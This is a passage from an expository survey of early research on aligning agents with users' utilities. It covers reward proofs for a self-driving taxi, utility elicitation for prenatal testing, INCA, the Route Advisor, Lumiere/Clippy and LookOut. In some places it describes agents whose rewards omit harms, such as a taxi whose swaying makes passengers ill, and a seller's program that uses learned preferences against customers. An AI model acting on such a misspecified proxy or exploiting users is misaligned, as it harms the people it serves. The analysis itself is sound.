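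The passenger corrections that Shapiro and Gervasio planned would be a partial remedy. If the program chose to cruise and the passenger said "Slow down!", the car would obey and adjust the weights in its value estimates so that slowing down scored higher than cruising in similar circumstances. To test this, they planned to start a car with fixed estimates, record how the probability of a correction changed with driving time, and give the passenger a satisfaction questionnaire. They had no results, but predicted that corrections would become rarer, down to a level that reflected the best policy possible within the car's legal skills.

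Corrections would help if a passenger got sick more easily than the designer had assumed. They would work less well for swaying, because a passenger may find it pleasant for ten minutes and feel ill only afterwards, when it is too late to object to any particular lane change. Even a prompt objection would have a lasting effect only if the car's readings distinguished swaying from an ordinary lane change. Shapiro and Gervasio made a related prediction, that adding parameters to the value estimates would reduce the number of corrections in the long run but slow learning. The corrections also replace the reward as the source of learning, so the proof of alignment, which is about a reward function, no longer applies to the result.

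*Safe Adaptation in an Automotive Vehicle*, a 2002 symposium paper by Miller, Massey and Gardner of Motorola, takes a different approach to change. It describes an assistant called the Driver Advocate, which was to decide how best to alert a distracted driver. The assistant had to keep adapting as sensors failed or mechanics replaced them, and as the driver's abilities changed. The driver stayed in control of the car, and the engineers counted the assistant as safe if the driver was no more likely to make a wrong choice with its advice than without it.

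Miller and colleagues planned to write each agent as a formal set of rules, some of them marked as constraints on its behaviour. They would prove as many constraints as they could and monitor the rest while the system ran. When learning produced a new version of an agent, the old version would run next to it until the engineers had enough experience to trust the new one. They were only starting the project, so they had no results and didn't know how much experience would be enough.

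Running two versions lets people notice a bad change before they depend on it, which Shapiro and Shachter's proof doesn't provide for. But somebody still has to judge which version is better. Miller and colleagues expected this to require observing how the system and driver behaved afterwards, because the quality of an answer is hard to check in advance. If they judged the taxi's driving styles by punctuality and hard manoeuvres, they would approve of swaying too. Both approaches therefore miss some harms to the passenger, because a constraint covers only those that somebody has described, and a reward function covers only those that its features reveal.

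### Whose utility

The proof covers one user. A second passenger sharing the taxi might hardly mind feeling sick, with a utility of 100 for arriving on time and −10 for nausea. Fast driving would be worth 85 to this passenger and smooth driving 78.5. The taxi can be functionally aligned with either passenger but not with both.

If the designer averages the two passengers' utilities, the taxi's choice can depend on the scale of each utility function, which is arbitrary. The original utilities average 72.5 for fast driving and about 75 for smooth driving, so the taxi drives smoothly. But the second passenger's preferences are represented just as well by 1,000 for arriving on time and −100 for nausea. The averages are then 455 and 428, so the taxi drives fast, even though neither passenger's preferences have changed. The definition of alignment doesn't specify how to weigh one passenger against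 the other, so the designer has to decide.

The calculation includes people outside the taxi only if the passenger cares about them, so even a perfectly aligned taxi needs fixed rules to protect them, as the Icarus cars did. Miller and colleagues' work had a similar gap. They listed as an open question how to decide which constraints affect the safety of the driver or of surrounding traffic and pedestrians.

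LaCroix, who asks for whom a system is aligned, also calls his version of the problem "structural", but his use of the word is unrelated to conditional independence. A taxi company, its passengers and the city could all accept Shapiro and Shachter's theorem and still disagree about whose utility the reward should equal.

### From a proof to a design method

A paper at the 2004 symposium set out to turn alignment into a practical method for building agents. It is probably *Communicating Values to Autonomous Agents*, published in AAAI's *Interaction between Humans and Autonomous Systems over Extended Operation*. According to its abstract, people hesitate to deploy autonomous systems because of the risks they perceive. The paper attributes the problem to communication rather than to the agent's skills, which designers usually blame. It argues that the agent needs a better representation of the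 user's interests so that its choices don't have unintended effects. The proposed method is supposed to produce agents that "provably act in their users' best interests".

The swaying taxi partly supports this diagnosis. It drives competently, but its passengers suffer because its reward leaves out something they care about. However, "provably" means only that the conclusion follows from the premises. Whether the taxi's features are sufficient depends on the roads, its sensors and how prone its passengers are to motion sickness, so a designer can find out only by testing.

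According to Shapiro and Gervasio, the designer must first give the agent surrogates for some of the features that determine the user's utility. The designer must then run a series of "simultaneous assessment experiments," which set the reward for each situation as the agent perceives it to the user's expected utility for the corresponding situation as the user sees it. In the taxi example, passengers could report after each test ride whether they could still catch their flight and how the journey felt, while the taxi recorded its own readings. The designer would then group rides with similar readings and average the passengers' utilities within each group.

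The taxi can still choose correctly when its rewards are slightly wrong. With 100 test rides of each kind, the typical error in the estimated chance of nausea is about 0.05 after a hard manoeuvre and 0.03 otherwise, or roughly 3 and 2 points of reward. If structural alignment holds and every reward is within ε points of the correct value, the user loses at most 2ε points of expected utility from the agent's choice, because the agent might overrate a bad option by ε and underrate the best one by as much. With an error of 3 points, the user could lose at most 6. Smooth driving is 11 points better than fast driving, so the taxi would still choose it.

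The amount of assessment is a more serious obstacle. Two yes-or-no features, punctuality and hard manoeuvres, give four situations to assess. Ten such features give 1,024, and at 100 rides for each the designer needs over 100,000 rides. The task is much smaller if utility splits into separate parts. If five of the features affect only punctuality and the other five only comfort, the designer can assess 32 combinations for each group, 64 in all. Shapiro and Gervasio acknowledge that the problem can become "quite large" without good surrogates, and say they are exploring ways to reduce the effort.

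Leaving out features to shorten the assessment is in tension with structural alignment, because each omitted feature is another way the agent might affect the user without any change in its reward. Checking that a feature is safe to leave out also takes rides, because the designer has to compare passengers' reactions across driving styles when the remaining readings are the same. For the two-feature taxi with three styles, the check needs up to twelve groups of rides instead of four. It would expose swaying only if someone had thought to include it among the styles tested.

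## Obtaining the user's utility function: patients' questions and schedulers' choices

Shapiro and Shachter's proof assumes that the designer already knows the user's utility function. In practice, someone has to obtain that function from each new user, who has probably never put such wants into numbers. Around 2000, researchers at Stanford and in nearby Palo Alto tried two ways to reduce this work. One was to ask a patient only the questions that could affect the advice she received. The other was to ask nothing and learn from the choices that users of a scheduling or navigation program already made.

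### What a full assessment costs

In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) studied decisions about prenatal testing. A pregnant woman chooses chorionic villus sampling (CVS), amniocentesis or no test, and then decides whether to continue the pregnancy. Both tests detect chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, but carry a risk of miscarriage. CVS is more accurate and available earlier, but its risk is higher.

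In their model, a woman's utility can depend on five attributes: the type of test (three values), the condition of the fetus (two), whether and how she loses the pregnancy (three), what she knows about the fetus's condition (three), and whether she can have a successful pregnancy later (two). That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 outcomes. Some are impossible or never occur in medical practice, but more than 70 remain.

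Suppose an interviewer assesses 70 outcomes with standard gambles. The best and worst outcomes set the ends of the scale, so 68 remain to be assessed. If each question halves the range of probabilities, four questions narrow each utility to one-sixteenth of the scale, for a total of 272 questions. At half a minute per question, the interview lasts more than two hours. According to Chajewska and colleagues, interviewers usually lower the probability in small steps instead, which takes longer.

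The number of questions falls sharply if the attributes contribute to utility separately:

u = u₁(test) + u₂(fetus) + u₃(loss) + u₄(knowledge) + u₅(future pregnancy)

The designer then needs only 3 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 13 numbers. But this formula relies on a strong assumption about what the woman wants, which an interviewer can check with two gambles, each giving her an even chance of two outcomes. In the first, she either keeps this pregnancy and can conceive again, or loses it and cannot. In the second, she either keeps this pregnancy but cannot conceive again, or loses it but can. Each attribute has the same chances in both gambles, so the sum gives them the same expected utility. A woman who most fears ending up with no child will prefer the second gamble, and no choice of the 13 numbers can represent her preference.

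A compromise is to put attributes that interact in the same term and add up the terms. Chajewska and colleagues give an example of such a structure that needs 27 numbers. At four questions per number, a user would still have to answer about 100 questions.

Clinicians had often avoided interviewing patients about their utilities by using one "universal" utility function for everyone. This led, for example, to the recommendation that every woman over 35 have a prenatal test. Chajewska and colleagues found that the best choice in their model depended considerably on a woman's own utilities, particularly her attitudes to miscarriage and to having a child with Down's syndrome. Advice based on a universal function would therefore be wrong for many women, even if the medical probabilities were accurate.

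### Asking only what could change the decision

They instead treated a new patient's utilities as unknown quantities with a known probability distribution. A program could estimate this distribution from the utility functions that medical centres had already collected from earlier patients. Starting with this *prior*, the program works out the best strategy, which covers both the choice of test and what to do after each possible result. If the expected loss from stopping is still too high, it asks the patient a question, updates the distribution with the answer, and repeats.

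To find the best strategy under this uncertainty, the program only has to replace each unknown utility with its average under the current distribution and then calculate expected utility as usual. This works because expected utility is a weighted sum of the utilities of the outcomes.

The value of a question is the amount by which the program expects the answer to improve the decision:

value = P(yes) × EU(best strategy after yes) + P(no) × EU(best strategy after no) − EU(best strategy now)

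In the airport example, driving fast had an expected utility of 0.8 and driving steadily had 0.5 + 0.5u, where u is the passenger's utility for the later flight. The two tied at u = 0.6. Suppose earlier passengers' values of u were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. Their average is 0.5, which gives driving steadily an expected utility of 0.75, so a car that asks the passenger nothing should drive fast.

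The program may now ask the passenger to make one choice, between the later flight for certain and a gamble that gives the booked flight with probability p and no trip otherwise. If the passenger chooses the later flight, u is above p.

| Probability p in the question | Chance the passenger takes the later flight | Average u if so | Steady driving's expected utility if so | Value of the question |
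|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2/3 | 0.60 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.65 | 0.825 | 0.0125 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.850 | 0.0167 |
| 0.7 | 1/6 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.0125 |

At p = 0.6, for instance, there is a one-in-three chance that the answer will switch the car to steady driving, for a gain of 0.05. If the passenger prefers the gamble, the car drives fast as before and there is no gain. The question is therefore worth 0.05/3 ≈ 0.0167. At p = 0.4, the question is worth nothing because neither answer leads to a better choice than driving fast, even though the answer would provide information about the passenger.

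Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable probability to ask about is always one at which two strategies are equally good, so the program has to compare only a limited number of questions for each outcome. In this example, that probability is 0.6, and one answer is enough to choose a strategy. The answer doesn't reveal whether u is 0.65 or 0.8, but the program drives steadily in either case. A question about an outcome that no available strategy can produce has no value unless the answer also gives information about the user's utilities for possible outcomes.

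The program stops asking questions when the expected loss from its current recommendation, averaged over the people the user might be, is below the designer's threshold. In the airport example, the expected loss before any question is also 0.0167. With a threshold of 0.02, the program would ask nothing and drive everyone fast, although a third of passengers would do better with steady driving and some would lose as much as 0.1.

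### Fifty-one utility functions

Chajewska and colleagues tested the method on 51 utility functions that other researchers had collected from pregnant women considering prenatal diagnosis. They repeatedly estimated the prior from four-fifths of the functions and tested the program on the remaining fifth. They ran the test with two stopping thresholds and for each possible age of the mother, since age changes the probability of an abnormality. For lack of data, they assumed that utilities don't change with age.

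| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions, depending on age | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Largest number of questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss in utility, depending on age | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest loss in utility | 0.28 | 0.087 |

These are very short interviews for a model with 108 outcomes. The program usually overestimated the remaining loss, so it asked too many questions more often than too few. An earlier method, from *Utility elicitation as a classification problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 1998), needed far more questions in the same domain and gave no guarantee about the loss.

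The largest loss under the looser threshold, 0.28, is worrying, though. On this scale, it is as bad for the woman as moving 28 percentage points of probability from the best outcome to the worst. The stricter threshold reduces the largest loss by more than two-thirds and requires only a few more questions, which seems worthwhile for a decision this important.

All these losses are calculated on the assumption that the stored utility functions are correct, which Chajewska and colleagues gave reasons to doubt. Different ways of eliciting utilities produce very different results for the same person. Even within the standard gamble, the final number depends on the order in which the interviewer tries the probabilities. People need training before they can answer, and even then a significant percentage answer inconsistently.

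The method has some protection against small errors of this kind. People answer most reliably when a question is far from their own indifference point, and the program asks about points where strategies tie, which usually differ from the individual woman's indifference point. In the test, the first question was on average 0.41 away from her indifference point, the second 0.21 and the third 0.13. Errors close to a tie also do little harm. A passenger whose true u is 0.65 but who answers as if it were 0.55 gets the wrong driving style and loses only 0.025.

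A large disagreement between two methods can't be dismissed in this way, because neither result is obviously the true one. Someone who has never thought about a choice between a certain miscarriage and a gamble on something worse may have no settled preference. She may form one while answering, and a different first question might have led her to another. The program would still stop after a few questions and report a small expected loss, because it assumes that she has a fixed utility function and that her answers reveal it. Chajewska and colleagues did suggest modelling how preferences change over time, and noted that practitioners had seen women rate an outcome differently depending on whether they knew a child with Down's syndrome.

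The prior can also mislead the program about someone unlike the earlier patients. If all the passengers on record had values of u between 0.2 and 0.55, no question would appear worth asking. A new passenger with a value of 0.9 would get fast driving and lose 0.15 without a chance to object. With 51 women in the collection, each prior rested on about 41 people. Chajewska and colleagues had so few data that they treated each woman's utilities for different outcomes as unrelated, although they expected her utilities for similar outcomes to be correlated. With a larger collection, the program could learn about several outcomes from one answer, which might shorten the interview further.

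### When no single question is worth asking

The formula for the value of a question covers only one step ahead. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) constructs a case in which this makes the program stop asking questions too early.

In one example, six outcomes are arranged in a circle. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes, with an average utility of 0.95 each, and dislikes the other four, at 0.05 each. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the liked pair. A seventh, safe outcome has an average utility of 0.75. The program can make one of six risky decisions, each with an even chance of producing either of two neighbouring outcomes, or a seventh decision that guarantees the safe outcome.

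With no information, each risky decision has an expected utility of 0.35, so the program picks the safe one. Suppose it asks about outcome 6 and learns that the user likes it. The user's favourites are then either 5 and 6 or 6 and 1. Betting on 5 and 6 yields 0.95 if right and 0.5 if wrong, an average of 0.725, which is still below the safe decision's 0.75. If the user dislikes outcome 6, the best bet is worth only 0.5. Neither answer changes the decision, so the question has no value by the one-step formula. By symmetry, the same is true for the other five outcomes in the circle, so the program never asks anything.

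Yet a second question would often identify the favourites exactly. If the user likes outcome 6, the program only has to ask about outcome 5. If the user doesn't, it has to ask two more questions. On average, the program needs about 2.7 questions to raise the expected utility from 0.75 to 0.95. Boutilier deducts 0.02 of utility for each question, so the program gives up about 0.05 to gain 0.20.

To find such sequences, Boutilier treated the interview itself as a sequential decision problem with a hidden state, known as a *partially observable Markov decision process* or POMDP. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which stays fixed. The program's actions are asking a question, which costs something, and making a final decision, which ends the interview. If P is the program's current distribution over utility functions, the value of being in that position is

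V(P) = max { max_d EU(d, P), max_q [−c(q) + γ Σᵣ Pr(r | q, P) V(Pᵣ)] }

The first part is the best decision d available now. In the second part, c(q) is the cost of question q, r is an answer, Pᵣ is the distribution after that answer, and γ is a discount factor. Because V also appears on the right-hand side, a question's value includes the value of later questions it makes useful. The probabilities Pr(r | q, P) can allow for mistaken answers, and Boutilier usually assumed an error rate of 3%.

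The formula requires a value for the user's time in the same units as the outcomes. If each question counts as a loss of 0.02, answering five is as bad as a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of getting the worst outcome instead of the best. That may be reasonable for someone buying a camera, but a woman deciding about a pregnancy would probably answer many more questions to avoid such a risk.

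The equation is also hard to solve, because there are infinitely many possible utility functions and infinitely many probabilities that each question could use. Boutilier approximated the solution in advance. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main part of this computation took more than three hours, and choosing each question then took a few hundredths of a second. His largest reported problem had 20 outcomes, far fewer than the prenatal model. He called the results preliminary and reported that the program frequently got stuck in loops or produced nonsensical questions because the approximation was too inaccurate. His example proves that choosing questions by looking only one step ahead can fail, but he hadn't yet produced a program that could replace that simpler method for patients.

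Wang and Boutilier later chose questions using *minimax regret*, a criterion that doesn't need a prior. The program considers every utility function consistent with the answers so far and picks the decision whose largest possible loss is smallest. If the answers show only that the airport passenger's u is between 0.2 and 0.8, fast driving loses at most 0.1 and steady driving at most 0.2, so the program drives fast. This protects unusual users better than averaging does, although it can give great weight to a utility function that hardly anyone has.

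Boutilier also mentioned a use of elicitation that doesn't serve the user. A seller's program could learn a customer's utilities, predict what the customer will buy, and use this to maximise the seller's profit. The customer would then have a reason to hide some preferences, and the interview would become an ordinary human principal-agent problem again.

### INCA: learning from a choice of schedules

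In *Learning User Evaluation Functions for Adaptive Scheduling Assistance*, Gervasio, Iba and Langley (1999) built INCA, an assistant that learned its user's preferences from the user's scheduling choices. INCA was designed to help people respond to spills and fires involving hazardous materials, when they have no time for an interview about gambles (Iba, Gervasio and colleagues, *Evaluating Computational Assistance for Crisis Response*).

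INCA first retrieves a schedule from a library of earlier cases. It then generates several modified versions and shows them to the user, who picks one to develop further. This continues until the user accepts a schedule. INCA scores each candidate with a weighted sum of its features. It can correct the weights after each pick, so training it takes no extra work.

The correction uses a modified version of the *perceptron* algorithm, one of the oldest methods in machine learning. In its standard form for comparisons, the program does nothing if it already scores the user's choice higher than the rejected alternative. Otherwise, it changes the weights w as follows:

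w ← w + α(x_chosen − x_rejected)

Here x stands for a schedule's features and α sets the step size. As an example with invented features and numbers, suppose INCA describes schedules by how quickly the crew controls the fire, how quickly it contains the spill and how many crew members stay in reserve, each on a scale from 0 to 1. INCA's current weights for these features are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| | Fire | Spill | Reserve | Score before | Score after |
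|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule A, fire first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.640 | 0.614 |
| Schedule B, spill first | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.570 | 0.586 |

INCA scores A higher, but the user picks B. B's feature values minus A's are −0.4, +0.5 and −0.1. With α = 0.1, the weights become 0.46, 0.35 and 0.19. INCA still scores A higher, but the gap has shrunk from 0.07 to 0.028, and a second such choice would reverse the order.

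The update also lowered the weight on keeping crew in reserve. The user may care a great deal about reserves and have chosen B despite its smaller reserve, but one choice can't show that. INCA would learn it if it later offered the user a choice between two schedules that differ mainly in their reserves.

A user can also tell INCA what to improve, in as much detail as they like. The broadest instruction is to improve the schedule, while the narrowest specifies a hazard, an action, a start time, a duration and the resources to use. This is a form of *adjustable autonomy*, an agent's ability to vary how much it decides itself and how much it leaves to a person. A detailed instruction leaves INCA less to decide and gives it more information about what the user considers important.

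To test the learning, Gervasio and colleagues used four types of synthetic users, programs that chose between schedules according to evaluation functions the researchers had written. The types differed in their functions and in how detailed their advice was. Langley's *Adaptive User Interfaces for Personalized Services* summarises all the experiments with INCA, some of which used human subjects. INCA got better at predicting users' choices over time and learned faster from more detailed guidance. Its advice helped more on harder problems, and a library of the user's own cases worked better than a generic one. A weighted sum gave useful predictions even when the user's real function had a different form.

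Synthetic users are useful because the researchers know the function INCA should recover. They are also easier to learn from than people. A person who has never dealt with a chlorine leak may find out what matters only by looking at several schedules, so INCA may learn from early choices that no longer reflect the person's preferences by the end.

INCA's weights also fall short of a utility function because the user chooses between definite schedules, and such choices carry no information about attitude to risk. Let v be the score that INCA has learned. A user whose utility is v and one whose utility is √v rank all definite schedules in the same order. Now suppose one plan is certain to score 0.49, while another has an even chance of scoring 1 or 0.04. The first user prefers the gamble, which has an expected utility of 0.52 against 0.49 for the certain plan, while the second prefers the certain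 plan, by 0.7 to 0.6. A program that used INCA's weights to choose under uncertainty would treat both users alike, although the difference matters to a fire crew. The standard gamble measures attitude to risk, but it is harder to answer.

### Only among the options shown

The Adaptive Route Advisor, an in-car navigation program, learned from drivers in much the same way. *A Route Advice Agent that Models Driver Preferences*, by Rogers, Fiechter and Langley, describes how the program scored a route by a weighted sum of features such as driving time, distance, intersections and turns, with lower scores for better routes. The ratio of two weights gives the exchange rate between those features. A driver with a rate of 30 between time and turns would drive up to 30 seconds longer to avoid a turn.

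Rogers and colleagues tested the learning method on paper with 24 people. Each person ranked four routes for each of 20 trips around Palo Alto, which gave six pairwise comparisons per trip and 120 per person. The personal models predicted people's preferences better than chance, though far from perfectly. A single model trained on all 2,880 comparisons did about as well as chance, despite having 24 times as much data. This is good evidence against a universal utility function, at least for routes.

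However, many of the personal exchange rates were negative. According to one subject's weights, a route with an extra turn was better only if it was also more than 1,027 feet longer, as if extra distance were a benefit.

Rogers and colleagues blamed the routes they had offered. Each trip had four: the fastest, the shortest, the one with the fewest intersections and the one with the fewest turns. Because each was the best on some measure, people never had to choose between two routes that differed only in length. If the fastest route tends to be long because it uses a highway, someone who picks it for its speed appears to prefer longer routes. The learned weights could reproduce many of these choices and still give terrible advice about a pointless detour.

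More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this. The designer can add common knowledge, for example by forbidding negative weights on time and distance, and Rogers and colleagues planned to use such background knowledge. The program can also vary the options it shows. The Route Advisor starts by offering two routes, the best one under its current model and one based on new weights, to reveal preferences the model has missed.

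The second route takes some of the driver's attention, and it may be a bad route. This problem was worse in INCA, because it started from old cases and used its learned weights to pick candidates. If its early weights undervalued spill control, it might rarely show a schedule that could correct them. In later work on a scheduling assistant called PLIANT, Gervasio and others compared several ways to pick candidates, balancing how much the program would learn from them against how much they would help the user now.

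### Corrections from the back seat

INCA and the Route Advisor both wait for the user to choose. A driving program acts on every cycle and can't stop to show its passenger a menu, so Shapiro and Gervasio planned to let users correct Icarus with spoken commands. A command could be as general as "Go around that guy!", and the car would decide whether to pass on the left or the right.

They meant to reuse INCA's learning method, treating each command as a choice of the passenger's action over the car's own. The main complication is that Icarus has an estimate for each plan in a nested stack, so one command has to change a set of estimates, whereas INCA had a single function to change.

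Shapiro and Gervasio predicted that corrections would become steadily rarer and then level off, and that extra parameters would lower the final correction rate but slow learning. They also expected the car to reach that rate after an acceptably small number of corrections, but gave no figure for how many a passenger would accept.

They also hoped to compare this with a car that learned from the passenger's numerical ratings. They expected commands to work faster, because a command names the better action directly. After a low rating for a minute of driving, the car has to infer which of its many actions the passenger disliked. But a rating can show how much the passenger minded, whereas someone mildly uncomfortable and someone terrified may both just say "Slow down!"

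The measure of disapproval was the share of recent driving time in which the passenger made a correction. That share falls when the car learns, but it could also fall, and be mistaken for learning, when the passenger dozes off, decides that complaining is pointless or gets used to bad driving. The planned satisfaction questionnaire would have helped distinguish passengers who were content from those who had given up complaining. It is unclear whether anyone carried out the experiment.

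## Lumiere and LookOut: deciding whether to act, ask or stay out of the way

Learning a user's lasting preferences may not be enough for a program to infer what the user wants right now. Someone who opens an email about lunch on Thursday may want to check a calendar, or may only be reading. Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research built two systems to handle this uncertainty. Lumiere estimated whether a person working on a spreadsheet needed help, and LookOut estimated whether a person reading an email wanted to schedule something.

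### Advisers in another room

Work on Lumiere began in 1993. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues first checked whether human experts could do Lumiere's job, as they describe in *The Lumière Project* (1998). They gave people tasks in Microsoft Excel and told them that an experimental help system would follow their activity and sometimes offer advice on a second monitor. The advice came from an expert in another room who could see the user's screen but didn't know the tasks. Researchers call this a "Wizard of Oz" study.

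The experts could work out what users were trying to do, but they were usually unsure, and sometimes understood only after a period of confusion. Bad advice was harmful because users often took it seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts then mistook this for a sign that they had guessed correctly, and gave more advice that led users further off course. With practice, the experts spoke up less often, broke their advice into small steps and began it with phrases like "if you are trying to do x".

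A program could make the same mistake if it assumed that users who followed its advice had wanted it. Like the motion sensor in the swaying taxi, this surrogate fails when the agent's own behaviour changes what a reading means. Horvitz and colleagues give no counts, so the study doesn't show how often users were sidetracked.

### From a pause to a probability

The studies produced a list of signs that someone may need help, such as searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity, undoing a command or closing a dialog box without using it. Lumiere linked these signs to the user's needs with a *Bayesian network*, which resembles an influence diagram with only the circles. In one small part of the network, the user's expertise and the difficulty of the task affect whether the user needs help. Needing help makes a pause and a menu search more likely, but a distraction can also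 cause a pause.

Suppose that one user in ten needs help at any given moment (these numbers are invented). Each sign changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(sign | needs help) / P(sign | doesn't need help)

The odds that the user needs help start at 1 to 9. If 60% of users who need help pause, compared with 20% of the others, a pause triples the odds to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. If 50% of those who need help have just searched the menus, compared with 5% of the others, a search multiplies the odds by another ten and raises the probability to 77%. This assumes that the two signs are independent once it is known whether the user needs help. If the program also knew that the telephone had just rung, the pause would be almost no evidence of a need for help, and the probability would be only about 53%.

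Signs also lose relevance with time. Experts specified how long each sign kept its full effect and how quickly it then faded, sometimes as a half-life measured in user actions.

Detecting the signs was difficult because Excel handled clicks and keystrokes, not patterns of behavior such as "menu surfing". The Excel team made a special version that reported some of these events, and Horvitz's group wrote a language for combining them into patterns, such as a scroll followed by several seconds of inactivity. The finished prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem. If the user typed a question, it combined evidence from the words and from recent actions.

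Lumiere also estimated the probability that the user wanted help at that moment, and opened a small window of advice when this rose above a threshold. The user set the threshold with a slider that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more", which *Lumiere Project* calls a "volume control". The user could keep typing while the window was open, and if they ignored it, it closed after displaying a brief apology.

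### What reached Office 97

In January 1997, Microsoft released the Office Assistant, an animated character that offered help in the Office 97 programs and was best known as a paper clip called Clippy. According to Technologizer's *Bob and Beyond* (2010), the Office group adopted the code of Microsoft Bob, an earlier commercial failure, partly because Horvitz's prototype had inspired them. Horvitz and colleagues list what happened to Lumiere's methods before the release.

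| | Lumiere prototype for Excel | Office Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Range | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals in each program, in less depth |
| Evidence from actions | Patterns of events over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| Typed questions | Combined with evidence from actions | Interpreted without that evidence |
| User's skill | Stored in a lasting profile | Ignored |
| When the Bayesian model offered help | On request, or when the probability passed the user's threshold | Only on request |

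The last difference matters most here. The Office team used fairly simple rules to bring the character forward with tips, and Horvitz writes that his group worried from the start that this would distract people. Hardcore Software's _042. Clippy, The F*cking Clown_, an account from inside the Office team, calls the Assistant a failed feature.

The failure is therefore poor evidence against using probabilities and utilities to time an interruption, because the Assistant never did so. It isn't evidence in favour either, because nobody released a version with Lumiere's threshold to compare. Horvitz had an interest in separating his research from an unpopular product, but his account fits what he said at the time. Salon (1997) reported a few months after the release that he was playing down the Assistant's intelligence and explaining that it used keywords to guess what a user was asking about.

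### Delegation against control

Researchers were then arguing about whether programs should take the initiative. Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology defended agents, while Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland defended *direct manipulation*, his term for interfaces in which people act on visible objects and see the results immediately.

Maes argued in *Intelligent Software* that direct manipulation would have to give way to some form of delegation, because computers were becoming more complex and more of their users were untrained. Her group built agents that looked for patterns in what a user did. If someone always forwarded messages containing the word "meeting" to an assistant, the agent might offer to forward them automatically.

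Maes and Shneiderman debated in public twice in 1997. In the published excerpts, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), Maes says she wouldn't repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for that, because she would rather somebody else did it. She had already accepted that agents would always make mistakes, saying in a 1995 remark collected by Elon University that delegating to anyone, human or program, means giving up some accuracy.

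Shneiderman wanted to give people better tools for doing things themselves. His FilmFinder plotted 1,500 films by year and popularity, and users narrowed the selection with sliders that updated the screen within a tenth of a second. In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, he doubted that a program could easily work out what a user intended. He argued that even occasional surprises do serious harm, because users have to stop to find out what happened and may worry about what the program will do next. Asking first would help, but the question could also disrupt the user's work. He also thought that talk of intelligent agents obscured the responsibility of the people who program and operate computers.

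During the debate, Maes suggested that an autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A member of the audience was photographing the event with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and almost all the pictures were unusable because the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, which was a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman concluded that people need some knowledge to use agents well, and accepted part of the blame for not having explained the camera.

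By the end of the debate, Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than its title suggests. Maes said agents should complement a good interface and that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman did not object to adaptive algorithms beneath a predictable interface. Much of the remaining disagreement came from the tasks they had in mind. Maes had chosen tasks where errors do little harm, such as recommending web pages, whereas Shneiderman pointed to pilots who switch off automatic systems they can't predict. A single rule based on expected utility can cover both kinds of task.

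### LookOut reads an email

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) tried to combine the two approaches. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the program can take the next step. His test case was LookOut, which ran on top of Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. In 2026, Mutlu was still teaching the paper to design students as the foundational framework for proactive systems.

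When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. It used a linear support vector machine, a method that gives each feature of the text a weight and adds up the weights. Horvitz's team first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

If the probability was high enough, LookOut searched the message for a date and time. It interpreted words like "tomorrow" relative to the day the sender wrote them, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to edit and save. If it couldn't identify a particular day, it showed the most likely week instead. Horvitz recommended doing less when uncertain as a general principle, since a smaller step that is correct still saves the user some work and leaves nothing to undo.

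### Three options and two thresholds

Let G mean that the user has the scheduling goal, and let p be its probability given the text of the message. The expected utility of acting, meaning opening the calendar without asking, is

EU(act) = p × u(act, G) + (1 − p) × u(act, not G)

and the expected utility of doing nothing is

EU(nothing) = p × u(nothing, G) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, not G)

Let b be the benefit of acting when the user has the goal, u(act, G) − u(nothing, G), and let c be the cost of acting when the user doesn't, u(nothing, not G) − u(act, not G). Acting is better when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means when p is above the threshold

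p* = c / (b + c)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that acting is worth 1 if the user has the goal and 0 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0.25 if the user has the goal and 1 if not. Then b = 0.75 and c = 1, so LookOut should act when p is above 1/1.75, or about 0.57.

LookOut could also ask. Suppose a question is worth 0.8 if the user has the goal, because answering it takes a moment, and 0.7 if not, because it interrupts for no reason. The three expected utilities are

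EU(act) = p

EU(nothing) = 1 − 0.75p

EU(ask) = 0.7 + 0.1p

Asking has higher expected utility than doing nothing once p exceeds 0.3/0.85 ≈ 0.35, the point where 0.7 + 0.1p = 1 − 0.75p. Acting has higher expected utility than asking once p exceeds 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78, where p = 0.7 + 0.1p. LookOut therefore does nothing below about 0.35, asks between 0.35 and 0.78, and acts above 0.78.

| Message | p | Nothing | Ask | Act |
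|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter that mentions a date | 0.2 | **0.85** | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| "We should have lunch some time" | 0.6 | 0.55 | **0.76** | 0.60 |
| "Can you meet at 3 on Thursday?" | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.79 | **0.90** |

Being able to ask is quite valuable for the lunch message, because LookOut would otherwise have to choose between two options that each have a large chance of being wrong.

Some learning agents of the period already had two such thresholds, one for suggesting an action and a higher one for taking it. Horvitz's equations give a reason for setting them at particular values. They also explain how Maes and Shneiderman could both be right about their own examples. If an unwanted suggestion of a web page lowers utility by 0.05, and a wanted one still raises it by 0.75, the threshold for making the suggestion without asking is about 0.06. If the unwanted action could crash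 an aircraft, the threshold is so close to 1 that the program should hardly ever act without asking.

### When an interruption costs more

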